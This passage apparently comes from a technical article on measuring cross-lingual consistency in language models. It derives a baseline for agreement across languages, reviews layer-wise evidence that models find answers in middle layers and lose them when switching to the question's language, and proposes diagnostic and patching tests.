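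We can derive the right baseline. Let p_a(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y in language a, and p_b(y) the same for language b. Two independent answers agree with probability Σp_a(y)² in language a, and with probability Σp_a(y)p_b(y) across the two languages. The average agreement within languages minus the agreement across them is

$$\frac{\sum_y p_a(y)^2+\sum_y p_b(y)^2}{2}-\sum_y p_a(y)\,p_b(y)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y\left[p_a(y)-p_b(y)\right]^2$$

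The gap between within-language and across-language agreement is zero only when the model gives each answer as often in one language as in the other. Suppose it answers "1992" 60% of the time and "1993" 40% of the time in both Hindi and Hebrew. Two answers then agree 52% of the time, whether they are in the same language or different ones. A test with one answer per language would find disagreement on 48% of attempts, none of it due to the change of language. The gap measures for agreement what the mismatch cost measures for F1.

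Agreement across languages also depends on accuracy, because a model that is always right always agrees with itself. Diskind and colleagues therefore compare agreement separately for pairs in which both answers are right, one is right or neither is. Shared errors are the most informative, because if a model gives the same wrong year in Hindi and Hebrew, accuracy can't explain the match. However, the same mistake may have appeared in training text in both languages.

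Finally, a model can find the answer in its middle layers and lose it in the last ones. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Llama 2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. "Ottawa" appeared in English in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Across many facts, the right answer rose in rank from about layer 12, and the switch to the question's language began around layer 28. When the model answered wrongly, the right answer had risen in a similar way but was lost at the switch. A shortcut that bypassed the last layers improved both accuracy and agreement between languages, which is stronger evidence for this explanation than the ranks alone.

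*PolyFact* (2026) reports the same kind of failure, in which a model retrieved "London" but didn't produce the Spanish "Londres". *Paths Not Taken* (2025) also found errors of a different kind, in which the correct English answer never formed. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that larger models favoured answers in the question's own language in their intermediate layers, and argues that this limits what they can draw from other languages. Some large gaps therefore reflect separate processing.

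In extractive tests, an encoder skips the last step of producing a word in another language because it only marks a span. Generative models must produce one, and the Llama base models that Gao and colleagues tested on XQuAD also encoded translations less similarly in their final layers.

### What to measure alongside the score

The evidence needed depends on the claim, but the score should always come from every combination of question and passage language, or from repeated answers if there is no passage.

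| Claim | Additional test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Similar geometry | CKA or nearest neighbours on translated sentences | No higher than with shuffled pairs |
| Aligned coordinates | Probe trained in one language and tested in another | Accurate in the first language, at chance in the other |
| Causal use | Patching an encoding from one language into a run in another | Output follows a same-language patch but ignores this one |

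None of the patching experiments above used extractive question answering. XQuAD would suit such an experiment because each passage has about five questions. Researchers could give a fine-tuned encoder an English passage and a Hindi question, then replace the question's encodings in an early layer with those of a different question about the same passage, written in either Hindi or English. They could then compare how often the model marked the other question's answer in each case. If it did so equally often in both cases but still scored poorly on ordinary Hindi questions, the errors would probably arise before that layer, while the model was still encoding the Hindi.
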